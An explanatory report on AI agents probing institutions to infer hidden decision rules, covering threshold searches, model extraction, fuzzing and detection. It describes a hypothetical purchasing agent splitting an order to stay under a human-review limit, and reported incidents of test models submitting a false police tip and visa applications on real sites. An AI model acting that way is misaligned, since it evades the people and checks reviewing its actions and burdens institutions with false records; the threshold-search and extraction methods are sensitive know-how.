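# Probing by AI agents: how test requests can reveal an institution's decision rules, and how such requests could be detected

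## What counts as probing an institution?

Companies and public bodies now receive orders, applications and technical drawings from AI agents. These agents are programs, built on large language models, that carry out a task over many steps and can act on outside systems such as web forms and ordering portals. Every answer gives the agent some information about how the recipient decides. An agent can vary its requests and compare the answers to work out rules that nobody told it, a practice usually called probing.

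Suppose a manufacturer uses a purchasing agent to restock bearings through a supplier's web portal. In its first week, the agent places orders for $4,200 and $6,500, and the portal confirms each within a second. An order for $12,000 isn't confirmed until the next morning, and the confirmation has an account manager's name on it. The agent then tries $9,400, which is confirmed at once, and $10,300, which is not. It writes in its working notes that orders above roughly $10,000 wait for a person. The following week, the factory needs $28,000 of bearings, and the agent splits the purchase into three orders of just over $9,300 each.

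This fictional case illustrates all the basic terms. A **decision rule** is whatever maps a request to an outcome. It may be written policy, software, human habit or a mixture; here it is a line of portal code plus the way the account manager usually handles the orders she receives. A **threshold** is the value of some feature of a request at which the outcome changes, about $10,000 in this case. **Feedback** is everything the requester can observe afterwards, including approval, refusal, reasons, price, delay and silence. Here the delay revealed the threshold, even though the supplier never refused anything.

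A **probe**, or exploratory request, is a request sent wholly or partly to learn how the recipient responds. **Probing** is sending a series of probes and using the answers to infer the recipient's decision rule. It is **adaptive** when the sender bases each request on earlier answers, as the agent did when it dropped to $9,400 after the $12,000 order stalled. **Ordinary task variation** means differences between requests that arise from the task itself, such as different customers, revised drafts and honest retries. If the factory really needed $9,400 of bearings on Tuesday and $10,300 on Thursday, those two orders are ordinary task variation, even though they would look the same to the supplier as probes.

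An agent can also probe with requests other than orders. An agent that handles a charity's paperwork might file a grant report with an optional section left blank, to see whether the funder's office sends it back. An engineering agent might upload a drawing of a metal bracket to a machine shop's quoting service with the wall a fifth of a millimetre thinner than the design requires, to see whether the service returns a price immediately or refers the drawing to an engineer.

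Researchers who test AI agents use much the same vocabulary. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) treats a hidden rule as a mapping from an agent's action to its outcome, and contains 256 test episodes built around such rules in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. The agent sees a case with several fields and picks one of four actions, ordered from mild to drastic. Only some of the fields matter, and the agent has to find out which. It sends trial cases of its own design through one tool and submits its actual decisions through another, so anyone reading the log can tell a probe from a decision by which tool was used. The bearing supplier can't distinguish them this way, because test orders and real orders come through the same form.

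### Four things that look the same at the receiving end

The supplier sees the amounts and times of the five orders but not the instructions behind them, and several quite different histories could have produced the same orders.

An agent may probe an institution because a user told it to. For example, a purchasing manager types "find out how big an order we can place before they review it", and the agent does so. This is *deliberate probing ordered by a user*. There is an instruction on record and a person who can answer for it. That person may have a legitimate purpose, for example if she is an auditor whom the supplier hired to test its controls.

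An agent may also *adopt probing by itself as a means to its task*. Suppose the manager asks only for bearings by Friday at the lowest price. The agent finds that a held order is delayed by a day, so it tests where the holds begin to help it meet the deadline, even though no human wanted to know the threshold. Something similar may have happened on a US Department of Education site. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site received more than 200,000 requests, apparently in search of school statistics. They included a series of odd inputs whose purpose the researchers could not determine without the agents' reasoning traces (the text in which a model works out what to do next).

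Developers can blur the line between an order and an agent's own initiative. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) train agents to explore and then run them in two stages, which they call Explore-then-Act. The agent first explores for a fixed number of steps without a task and summarizes what it found. It then receives the task, with the summary in its prompt. They tested this in simulated households, science labs and crafting games, where the exploration affects no one. If the agent were dealing with a real supplier, the first stage would consist entirely of probes built in by the developer, rather than ordered by the user or thought up by the agent during a job.

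*Learning as a by-product of honest requests* needs no test orders. A factory that buys bearings every few days will, within a year, have sent orders of most sizes, and sorting the order history by amount will show the threshold. An agent may not pick it up, however. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents act on useful things they come across. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across a ready solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts.

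Agents seem to do better when they can see finished cases. By default, Wang and colleagues removed these cases from the agent's context, leaving it only its own probes to reason from. When they left the cases in, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. So a purchasing agent is well placed to learn a supplier's habits without trying to if it starts each morning with a year of orders in its context, but probably not if it starts with none.

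An institution may also receive *requests sent by mistake during testing*, when nobody is trying to learn anything about it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which a Claude model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on random webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, and the model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) reports that one of the company's testing models sent 20 visa applications to the State Department.

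The supplier needs to know which of these it is facing to decide whether it should complain to the customer, to the company that built the customer's agent, to a laboratory that did not properly contain its test, or to nobody.

### Exploration, exploitation and requests that do both

Researchers who study learning call the two motives exploration, which is trying something to find out what happens, and exploitation, which is using what one already knows. A buyer exploits by ordering the quantity that has always cleared, and explores by ordering more to see what happens, risking a day's delay for knowledge that might save many days later. A buyer who never explores may spend years splitting orders to stay under a limit that the supplier dropped long ago, while one who only explores never gets the bearings the factory needs.

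The idea of probing is older than AI agents. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller working on an uncertain process must both steer the process towards the goal and disturb it enough to learn how it behaves. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) identifies this "dual effect" as a case of the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Because a single action can serve both purposes, there may be no clear answer to whether an order placed with an institution was business or a probe.

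Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, sets out one way to write this down. It comes from active inference, a theory of how agents choose actions, in which the score of a plan is a sum:

score of a plan = pragmatic value + epistemic value

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected result fits what the agent prefers. Epistemic value measures how much the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks the review limit is equally likely to be $5,000 or $10,000. An order for $3,000 clears under both limits, so its epistemic value is zero. An order for $7,000 clears if the limit is $10,000 and waits for review if it is $5,000, so the agent will learn the limit from the answer. The order's epistemic value is therefore one bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide.

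The answer to an order for $7,000 of bearings gives the sender one bit of information whether or not the factory needs them. The need changes only the order's pragmatic value. Whether a request is a probe therefore depends on the sender's reasons as well as the information it yields. One workable test is how different the request would have been if the answer could teach the sender nothing. A factory that needed $7,000 of bearings would have sent the same order, so no part of it is a probe. If the factory needed $4,900 of bearings and the agent ordered $5,100 to see how the institution would respond, $200 of the order is a probe. If the factory needed none, the whole order is a probe. Probing is a matter of degree, and much of it will fall between these extremes.

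There are also situations where learning gives no reason to prefer one action over another. Corva starts from a standard simple control system in which every action yields the same amount of information, so the controller can ignore learning and just pursue its goal. If the sensor gets noisier as the system moves away from it, the controller again has a reason to consider what each action would teach it. In the worked example, staying put yields about 0.55 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.4 bits) and moving away yields about 0.17. When a supplier prints its review limit on the order form, its customers are in a situation like the simple system, because no order can teach them anything more about the limit.

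Agents left to themselves often explore rather little. Ye and colleagues describe a pattern of "premature exploitation", in which an agent acts on what it learned in training before it has explored its environment. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of learning from experience in unfamiliar settings, reports a similar result. Agents reuse whatever worked before more often than people do, and people vary their strategies more from one round to the next.

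Models differ widely, though. Among the eight that Wang and colleagues tested, the average number of distinct probes ranged from about 5 for Llama-3.1-8B to 113 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. No model reached 70% on a scale where random choice scores zero and perfect choice scores 100. DeepSeek's model probed the most but scored 53%, while Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67% with 88 probes. Counting requests therefore gives an institution a poor idea of how much the sender has learned.

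Agents can exceed these scores. *Schema* (2026) presents a harness (software wrapped around a model) that has the model write its guess about an unknown environment as a program and check the program against everything it has seen. An agent using this harness solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a test of finding hidden rules, and matched human performance at working out how an unknown environment behaves.

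### What each side has at stake

Probing uses up the supplier's staff time. If 200 customers' agents each send five test orders above the limit, and the account manager spends ten minutes on each order, the supplier loses about 167 working hours without making a sale.

The harm from false records is harder to estimate. An order that the agent cancels the next day may already have gone into a demand forecast, and an invented tip may sit in a case file. The mistakes from Anthropic's tests did little harm of this kind. Philadelphia police said the tip was flagged as spam and went no further, according to Bot Mutiny, and a State Department official told Curi and colleagues that none of the visa applications were processed. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of its cases minimal. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. A small office that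 reads every form by hand would also have had to read the false ones.

The third loss is that some rules stop working once people know them. The supplier uses its $10,000 limit to guard against fraud and unpaid bills, because order size is easier to check than either risk. This works while customers choose their order sizes for reasons unrelated to the limit. Once customers know the limit, orders bunch just below it, and the account manager mostly reviews orders from customers who don't know about it.

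Many rules still work after requesters discover them. The harm depends on whether a requester can satisfy the rule without serving its purpose. Suppose a building office rejects beams below a certain strength, and an engineer's agent finds the threshold by resubmitting drawings. The agent will then submit drawings with beams that are strong enough, which is what the office wanted.

Customers also have a legitimate reason to want to know the rules, because people cannot comply with a rule, plan around it or argue that it is unfair if they cannot see it. A factory may lose a shift if its order for bearings waits overnight for a signature, so it has an obvious interest in knowing which orders will wait. Lawmakers often side with the customer. In the US, for example, lenders who turn down an application for credit must give the applicant their reasons or tell them they have the right to ask.

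Many institutions go further and invite such questions. The US Food and Drug Administration takes written questions from makers of medical devices before they submit anything for approval. The Internal Revenue Service will, for a fee, rule on how it would tax a planned transaction, and planning offices in England sell advice to people who have not yet applied. These enquiries are not probes, because they ask openly for what the sender wants to know. The purchasing agent could have asked the supplier whether large orders go to a person, and the supplier might well have told it.

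Asking an institution how it decides is sometimes useless because an honest answer would embarrass it. A landlord who turns away Black tenants will not say so when asked. Housing investigators in the United States therefore use paired testing. They send two people, matched in everything relevant except race, to ask about the same flat, then compare what each is told. Both testers take up the landlord's time by posing as prospective tenants, which is probing by any definition. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information could sue.

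A requester seems to have the strongest claim to be told a rule when it decides what they get, such as a loan, a permit or a flat. The claim is weaker when the rule only decides whom the institution will check, as the bearing supplier's did. Even then, the rule can be public. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and that threshold is public. Congress made it a crime to split up deposits to stay under it.

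## How do varied requests reveal a hidden rule?

Suppose the purchasing agent moves to a new supplier. It knows that orders above some threshold between $0 and $100,000 wait for a person's approval. To find the threshold to within $100, the agent must identify which of the range's 1,000 intervals of $100 contains it.

The agent can use bisection. It orders an amount in the middle of the range, sees whether the order clears, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. If the true threshold is $37,000, the search runs like this:

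| Order | Amount | Result | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | waits | $0–$50,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | clears | $25,000–$50,000 |
| 3 | $37,500 | waits | $25,000–$37,500 |
| 4 | $31,250 | clears | $31,250–$37,500 |
| 5 | $34,375 | clears | $34,375–$37,500 |
| 6 | $35,938 | clears | $35,938–$37,500 |
| 7 | $36,719 | clears | $36,719–$37,500 |
| 8 | $37,109 | waits | $36,719–$37,109 |
| 9 | $36,914 | clears | $36,914–$37,109 |
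| 10 | $37,012 | waits | $36,914–$37,012 |

Each answer halves the range, so the agent needs ten requests to narrow 1,000 intervals to one (log2(1,000) is 9.97, rounded up). Finding the threshold to within $1 would take only 17 requests. If the agent correctly assumes that the supplier set the limit at a multiple of $5,000, it has 20 candidates and needs only five requests.

If the order sizes are random, the agent still knows that the threshold lies between the largest order that cleared and the smallest that waited. After m random orders, those two are on average about $200,000/m apart, so narrowing the gap to $100 takes about 2,000 orders. A factory's agent that orders three times a week would know the threshold to within about $1,300 after a year. In general, according to Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, a learner that may misjudge a share ε of cases needs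 on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. Here ε is one in a thousand, so the agent needs 1,000 or more random examples.

Bisection needs fewer orders because it chooses each one based on the earlier answers. Once the range has shrunk to $1,000, 99 in 100 random orders fall outside it, and the agent could already predict their outcomes. Bisection always picks an order that is as likely to wait as to clear, so each answer provides a full bit of information. An agent that chose evenly spaced orders in advance would need 999 of them, which is little better than ordering at random.

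Language models also learn more from requests they choose than from random examples. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. Its scores stopped improving after about ten random examples but kept rising when it chose its own queries. A second copy that only read those queries and their answers improved less, so part of the benefit came from forming a guess and testing it. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) found that models with stronger reasoning asked more informative yes-or-no questions, especially early in a search.

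### When some answers are wrong

Real institutions are less consistent than the supplier in the table. A clerk may approve a large order without the usual check on a busy Friday, or a stock shortage may delay a small one. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the chance that all ten answers in a bisection are right is only 35%, and a single early error permanently confines the search to the wrong half of the range.

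The agent can recover by sending more requests, and information theory gives the number. The binary entropy H(p) measures, in bits, how uncertain a yes-or-no event is when one of its outcomes has probability p:

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and H(0.1) is about 0.47 bits. An answer that is wrong one time in ten therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The agent still needs 9.97 bits, so it must make about 9.97/0.53, or 19, requests.

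That is close to the minimum. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that, over a large range, no method that rarely fails can use many fewer requests on average. A real search takes somewhat more. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) includes a formula from earlier work that gives about 33 requests for 95% confidence. The obvious alternative, sending each of the ten orders seven times and going with the majority, takes up to 70.

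In the efficient method, the agent gives each of the 1,000 intervals a probability instead of discarding half the range after each answer. It then orders the amount that has half the total probability on either side. If the first order, for $50,000, waits, the chance that the threshold lies below $50,000 rises from 50% to 90%. The next order is for about $27,800, not $25,000, because the agent still gives the upper half a 10% chance. An early mistake adds a few requests, but later answers correct it.

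Gretta and Price also consider a harder case, in which answers get less certain near the threshold. A reviewer may always check orders of $60,000, never check orders of $10,000, and use her judgement around $37,000. At best, the agent can then look for the amount at which half of orders wait for a check. If orders below that amount wait four times in ten and orders above it six times in ten, each answer gives about 0.03 bits of information and the search takes roughly 340 requests. Bisection also leads the agent to test the amounts where the answers are least reliable.

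These figures assume that errors are independent. If the clerk has put this customer on a watch list, every repeat of the order will wait, and the agent will grow more confident in a false conclusion.

### Learning by query and copying a model

Bisection is a simple case of what learning theorists call membership-query learning, in which the learner makes up cases and asks which side of the rule each falls on. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares this with other kinds of query, including the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and is told either that the rule is correct or given a case where it fails. Institutions routinely answer membership queries but hardly ever answer equivalence queries, so the agent usually gets no confirmation that it has found the whole rule.

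Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, connected this theory to model extraction, which means copying a machine-learning model's behaviour by querying it. In their definition, the attacker knows the general type of rule the model uses, chooses and sends up to q queries, and then outputs a copy. The attack succeeds if the copy's error is at most ε.

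A membership-query learner infers a rule by choosing inputs and observing the rule's output for each one. A learner that reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ using q queries is also an extraction attack with the same error, success rate and number of queries, because an attacker can simply run the learner. Any advance in learning from chosen queries is therefore also an advance in copying rules. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker assumes the wrong type of rule, such as a weighted sum when the institution uses a decision tree.

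Their experiments included rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off, as a credit score does. Copying a rule with d features took about 2d log(1/ε) queries, so doubling the number of features doubles the number of queries. They copied a rule with 64 features almost exactly in 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's price at the time.

They also proved that random answers slow the learner only a little. If every answer has the same chance ρ of being wrong, and ρ is below one half, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority. The number of queries then grows by at most this factor:

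8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ)

The original number of queries, q, enters only through its logarithm, so a complicated rule is hardly better protected than a simple one. The bound is loose. For the ten-request search with one answer in ten wrong, it allows about 660 requests, although 70 are enough.

When the service gave the wrong answer 40% of the time, a learner designed to handle noise copied the 64-feature rule in 36,546 queries. That was forty times as many, and it raised the bill to $3.65. A fortyfold increase would matter much more if each query were an order for bearings. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that invented cases are also harder to use when a person answers the queries, because some of the cases will make no sense to her.

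### Rules with several features

Weighted sums are easy to learn because every feature has some effect wherever the search starts. But many institutional rules combine conditions. Suppose the supplier reviews an order only if it exceeds $37,000, ships abroad and comes from an account less than 90 days old. A customer with a two-year-old account could bisect order amounts indefinitely without triggering a review.

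The rule is easier to find once the agent has one order that waited. The agent can resend that order with one feature changed each time, and whenever the changed order clears, that feature is part of the rule. With 20 features, this takes 20 requests, plus a bisection to find the cutoff for each numeric feature. Without such an order, the agent has to find the right combination by chance. If a rule has ten yes-or-no conditions that must all be true, a random order meets them one time in 1,024.

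When several explanations fit the answers so far, the best next request is one for which they predict different answers. *Schema*, a harness that has a model write its guess as a program, works this way. In one DiG-bench game, the agent asks whether strings of letters satisfy a hidden rule. By trying strings with different letter orders and counts, the agent using *Schema* found a rule that a simpler harness missed. DiG-bench had reported that the strongest model won 71.4% of games overall and 40% on the two hardest levels.

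Agents without such help often choose poor probes. When Wang and colleagues forced their eight models to probe more, the average rose from 34 distinct probes to 54, but scores fell slightly. In the ordinary runs, 68% of the features that agents named as relevant were relevant, but agents found only 61% of the relevant features. They tended to settle on a rule that was correct but incomplete.

### Rules that remember the applicant

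The searches so far assume that the supplier treats each order on its own. Suppose instead that its limit is $37,000 for customers in good standing, $20,000 after one late payment, and zero after two. The supplier now has three states, and its response to an order depends on both the state and the amount. The agent needs ten requests for each of the two unknown thresholds, and it must pay late to reach the second. It may then be unable to return to good standing to check the first.

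Computer scientists study such systems as automata, machines that move between a limited number of states. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) notes that learners usually treat queries as independent and often reset the system before each one to ensure this. An agent can reset a simulator, though this may be slow, but it can't reset a supplier's memory of its customers.

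Learning a system's rules also takes more work when the system has more states. According to *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013), a classic algorithm of Angluin's, which relies on equivalence queries, needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states, and a version that works without resets runs a separate copy of the learner for each state. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) deals with systems that have thresholds as well as states. In the worst case, the number of states and the number of inputs the learner must tell apart each add separately to the queries needed, but in the paper's experiments the learner usually discovered the states and input distinctions together and needed far fewer queries.

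An agent's probes leave a history that can change the rule it is trying to measure. For example, a customer that has placed and cancelled nine large orders may be treated differently on the tenth than on the first.

### Slow answers and moving thresholds

Delay hinders probing less when only large orders are slow. If small orders clear within a second, the agent can tell after a minute of silence that an order is waiting. Delay is a real obstacle at an office that takes two weeks over every application, so ten requests in sequence would take 20 weeks.

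The agent can save time by sending several requests at once. *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning* describes a form of binary search that divides the list into more than two parts at each step. Nine applications for evenly spaced amounts divide the range into ten parts, and three such rounds narrow 1,000 intervals to one.

| Requests per round | Rounds | Total requests | Time at two weeks a round |
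|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 weeks |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 6 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 2 weeks |

If the threshold drifts by up to $500 a month in either direction, last month's $100 range grows to $1,100, and the agent has to search again. Four requests a month are enough to narrow the range back to $100 or less. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (2021) studies a similar problem, in which a seller sees only whether a buyer accepts each price while the buyer's valuation changes. Pricing slightly too high is worse for the seller than pricing slightly too low, because it loses the whole sale rather than a little money. The purchasing agent has the same reason to keep its orders a little below the limit, since an order just over it delays the agent by a day.

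Agents have more trouble when the rule itself changes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, partway through and without notice, a new feature replaced one of the relevant features and the effect of a third reversed. Among the six models that had been doing better than chance, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change, and by the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. Agents were better at noticing that a different feature mattered than that a familiar one's effect had reversed.

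### Why a reason reveals more than a refusal

A yes-or-no answer gives the agent at most one bit of information, and the threshold search needs ten. If the supplier replies that "orders above $37,000 need a manager's approval", the agent gets all ten at once. Less complete reasons also help. If a refusal letter cites the age of the account, the agent learns which of 20 features to run the search on, though not the threshold itself.

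Scores can reveal more than yes-or-no answers. If a lender returns a score that is a weighted sum of d features plus a constant, each score gives one equation in d + 1 unknowns. Scores from d + 1 suitably varied applications are enough to solve for the weights and the constant exactly. The 64-feature rule that took 900 yes-or-no queries would require only 65 scores.

Some services also report the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) compared copying image classifiers from gradients with copying them from plain answers. Copying the simplest model took one gradient query instead of 784 ordinary ones. A small neural network for reading handwritten digits took 10 instead of 1,000. For two larger networks, copying from gradients needed only about a tenth as many queries, a smaller reduction.

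A "counterfactual" explanation tells an applicant what change would have reversed the decision, for example that a request for $4,000 less would have been approved. This is the most useful kind of explanation for someone who wants to reapply, but the same information reveals a point on the boundary between approval and refusal. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes one study in which a copy of a model, trained on 1,000 counterfactual explanations, agreed with the original about 93% of the time. In another study, attackers recovered whole decision trees exactly.

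The survey suggests that not all explanations are dangerous. Scores for the importance of individual pixels, for instance, gave an attacker too little information to copy an image model. The danger depends on how closely the explanation reflects the quantity the attacker needs, and a clerk's "insufficient documentation" may barely reflect it.

### What stays hidden

Probing cannot fully recover discretion. If identical orders sometimes wait and sometimes clear, the agent can estimate how often, and a hundred repeats would give the rate to within about ten percentage points. But the agent won't know that the account manager was thinking of a dispute in March, or that the customer's sales contact had phoned her that morning, because neither fact is in the order. Where her judgement varies with something the agent can see, such as the day of the week, the agent can include that as another feature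 and learn its effect.

Rarely used rules are hard to find for a different reason. Suppose that, because of an old fraud, the supplier also reviews any order between $21,300 and $21,400. The bisection in the table would miss this rule. Even an agent that suspected such a band existed would have to try the $100 intervals below the limit one by one, since each order that clears rules out only its own interval. Dasgupta proves that for targets this narrow, cleverly chosen requests do no better than random ones. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, note that finding the first example of a rare class can use up all the available queries, but that bisection is enough once one example is known. A customer who hears from a colleague that an order for $21,350 was once held up can therefore skip nearly all this searching.

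An agent also can't prove that no such rule exists. To be 95% sure that no undiscovered rule affects more than one order in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 typical orders in a row without an unexpected response. Even then, it could miss a rule that doesn't change the response, such as one that clears an order at once butَadds it to a list for the supplier's auditors.

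## What do fuzzing and the probing of content moderation teach?

Software testers have sent programs deliberately odd inputs since the 1980s, and people who make a living from online videos have tested YouTube's rules in much the same way. Both groups have recorded in detail what they tried, what resources they used and what mistakes they made.

### How fuzzing works

During a storm one night in the late 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a phone line when the rain added stray characters to what he typed, crashing some of the programs that received them. Miller, Fredriksen and So then tested this effect deliberately, as they describe in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). They wrote a program that produced up to 100,000 random characters at a time and fed its output to 88 standard Unix programs, including text editors, compilers and a mail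 program. On each of the six versions of Unix they tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. IFIP Working Group 10.4's *Miller, Fredriksen, and So win the 2022 Jean-Claude Laprie Award* (2022) credits the paper, which a journal published in 1990, with launching the field of fuzz testing, or fuzzing.

Random characters rarely get far into a program, because most programs reject malformed input straight away. Many modern fuzzers therefore use *coverage guidance*, which means that they record which parts of the program's code each input reaches. The fuzzer works in a loop:

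1. It takes a seed, which is an ordinary valid input such as an image file.
2. It makes a mutated copy by changing, deleting or repeating some of the bytes.
3. It runs the program on the copy and records which code the program executed.
4. If the copy reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise it throws the copy away. It saves any copy that crashes the program for the programmers to study, then goes back to the first step.

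Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes, and checks those bytes one after another. A random file passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random gets the first one right after about 1,000 tries. The program then runs the code that checks the second byte. Because that code hasn't run before, the fuzzer keeps the file and works from it. Getting all four bytes right takes about 4,000 tries in total.

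Institutions don't show outsiders which of their rules a request has reached, but an agent can use any sign of progress instead. For example, a rule with ten yes-or-no conditions is hard to satisfy by chance. But if an agency checks the conditions in a fixed order and its website shows how far each application got, an agent can change one answer at a time and keep every change that moves the application forward. After the first application, it will need at most 55 more to meet all ten conditions. Status pages, case numbers and the name of whoever signs the reply can all reveal such progress.

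### Comparing answers to related inputs

A crash is easy to notice, but a tax program that calculates a refund $300 too high doesn't crash. To spot the mistake, a tester would have to know the correct refund, and working that out for a complicated return takes an expert. Testers call this the oracle problem. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by comparing the program's answers to two related inputs. For example, a tester may not know what a particular blind taxpayer owes, but US law gives blind people a larger deduction, so she should never owe more than a sighted taxpayer with the same finances.

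In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 such relations with the help of tax experts and used them to test OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing US tax returns. Their tool generates a taxpayer and a second one who differs in a specified way, runs both through the program and compares the refunds. If the refunds break the relation by more than a dollar, the tool records a failure. It starts the next search from the worst failure so far, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from its most useful seeds. After 90 passes in a row, it counts the relation as holding for at least 95% of similar pairs.

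One relation concerned a tax credit for workers on low incomes. In 2020, a married couple filing together could not receive the credit if they earned more than $56,844, so claiming it should not have changed the refund of a couple above that limit. In the 2020 version of the program, claiming it changed the refund in every pair tested, because the program did not properly check the income limit. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed the same test.

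Comparing only two taxpayers can miss larger mistakes. A program that wrongly taxed all income at 12% would still charge richer people more, so it would pass a test that checks only for that. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares how fast the tax rises between several taxpayers. A language model reads the tax rules and suggests the test cases, including sets of incomes on either side of a threshold. In the rules used, the rate for a single person rises from 10% to 12% at $11,600. The tax should rise by 10 cents for each extra dollar between incomes of $11,400 and $11,500, and by an average of 11.8 cents between $11,500 and $12,500. The flat-rate program would fail because it would charge 12 cents for each extra dollar in both ranges.

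Metamorphic testing works on institutions as well as programs. Housing investigators use it when they run paired tests. Nobody knows which flats a landlord ought to offer a given applicant, but both testers should get the same answer. The tester needs to start with a relation that ought to hold, usually one taken from published rules. The method is therefore good at finding places where an institution doesn't apply its published rules, but poor at finding a secret limit like the bearing supplier's. An honest requester can use such a gap as grounds for a complaint, while a dishonest one can use it to claim a credit that nobody checks.

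### What AI agents have added

By 2026, AI agents had begun to choose where fuzzers should look. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents built on general-purpose models to search for flaws in operating systems, hardware drivers and web applications. They found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many web servers and phones use, even though Google's fuzzer had been testing the kernel continuously since 2016.

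One of these bugs had been in the kernel for more than four years. It appeared only when two parts of the kernel did different things at almost the same moment. The fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code, but it could already reach both parts separately, so it would not keep an input that came close to triggering the bug. An agent identified which functions might interfere with each other and directed the fuzzer to concentrate on them until the kernel crashed. The agent then needed several hours and many failed attempts to confirm the cause.

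An agent probing an institution could reason the same way. Bisection would miss the bearing supplier's special rule for orders between $21,300 and $21,400, but an agent might guess where to look if it had read a news report about the fraud that led to the rule.

Another flaw that Bajaj and colleagues found appeared only partway through a long exchange between two computers. The agent had to write a program that played one side of the exchange, step by step, until Apple's operating system reached the vulnerable state. Dealing with an agency can be similar. For example, an appeal is possible only after an application and a refusal. But in all this work the agents could study the program itself, as source code or in compiled form, whereas an outsider studying an institution has only its forms, guidance and answers.

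### Why institutions are harder to fuzz

Fuzzing relies on being able to restart the program and repeat a test. Miller and colleagues could rerun any test with the same random characters, and the program kept nothing from the previous run. An agent can't reset the bearing supplier in this way. Some software failures are also hard to repeat. The four-year-old Linux bug depended on timing, so the same input did not reliably reproduce the crash.

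Each run of a program also takes almost no time. For the income-limit relation, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues generated more than 18,000 test cases in 15 minutes. If the supplier's account manager spent ten minutes on each of 18,000 orders, she would need 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and she would stop answering long before she finished.

An institution's failures are also harder to see than a program's. When a Unix program crashed, it left behind a file, which the researchers' scripts looked for after every run. When an agency wrongly approves an application, the approval letter looks like any other. The applicant can discover the error only by comparing cases or waiting for an audit.

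Institutions can also change their rules once they notice that somebody is testing them. A supplier that noticed a series of test orders, for example, could move its review limit the same afternoon. Programs often stay the same for years. In an exchange that McVoy (2022) quotes, the Unix pioneer Douglas McIlroy recalls that Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of Unix, once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed, and nobody bothered to fix them. Miller and colleagues documented similar failures some years later. *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) reports that many of the bugs they had found were still there after five years, and that 15–43% of programs on commercial versions of Unix still failed. TUHS's *fuzz testing of Unix-family utilities*, a post on a Unix history mailing list, describes much the same causes of failure in a much later repeat of the tests.

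These obstacles disappear where an institution has put part of its rule into software that anyone can run. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues ran tens of thousands of fictitious taxpayers through tax software without sending the tax authority a single return. A taxpayer's agent could likewise try thousands of versions of a return privately and file only one, and the authority would see nothing unusual. The agent would learn how the authority calculates tax, but not how it chooses whom to audit, because the software doesn't contain that part of the rule. Eligibility calculators and instant-quote pages can be probed in the same way.

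### A rule made of software and people

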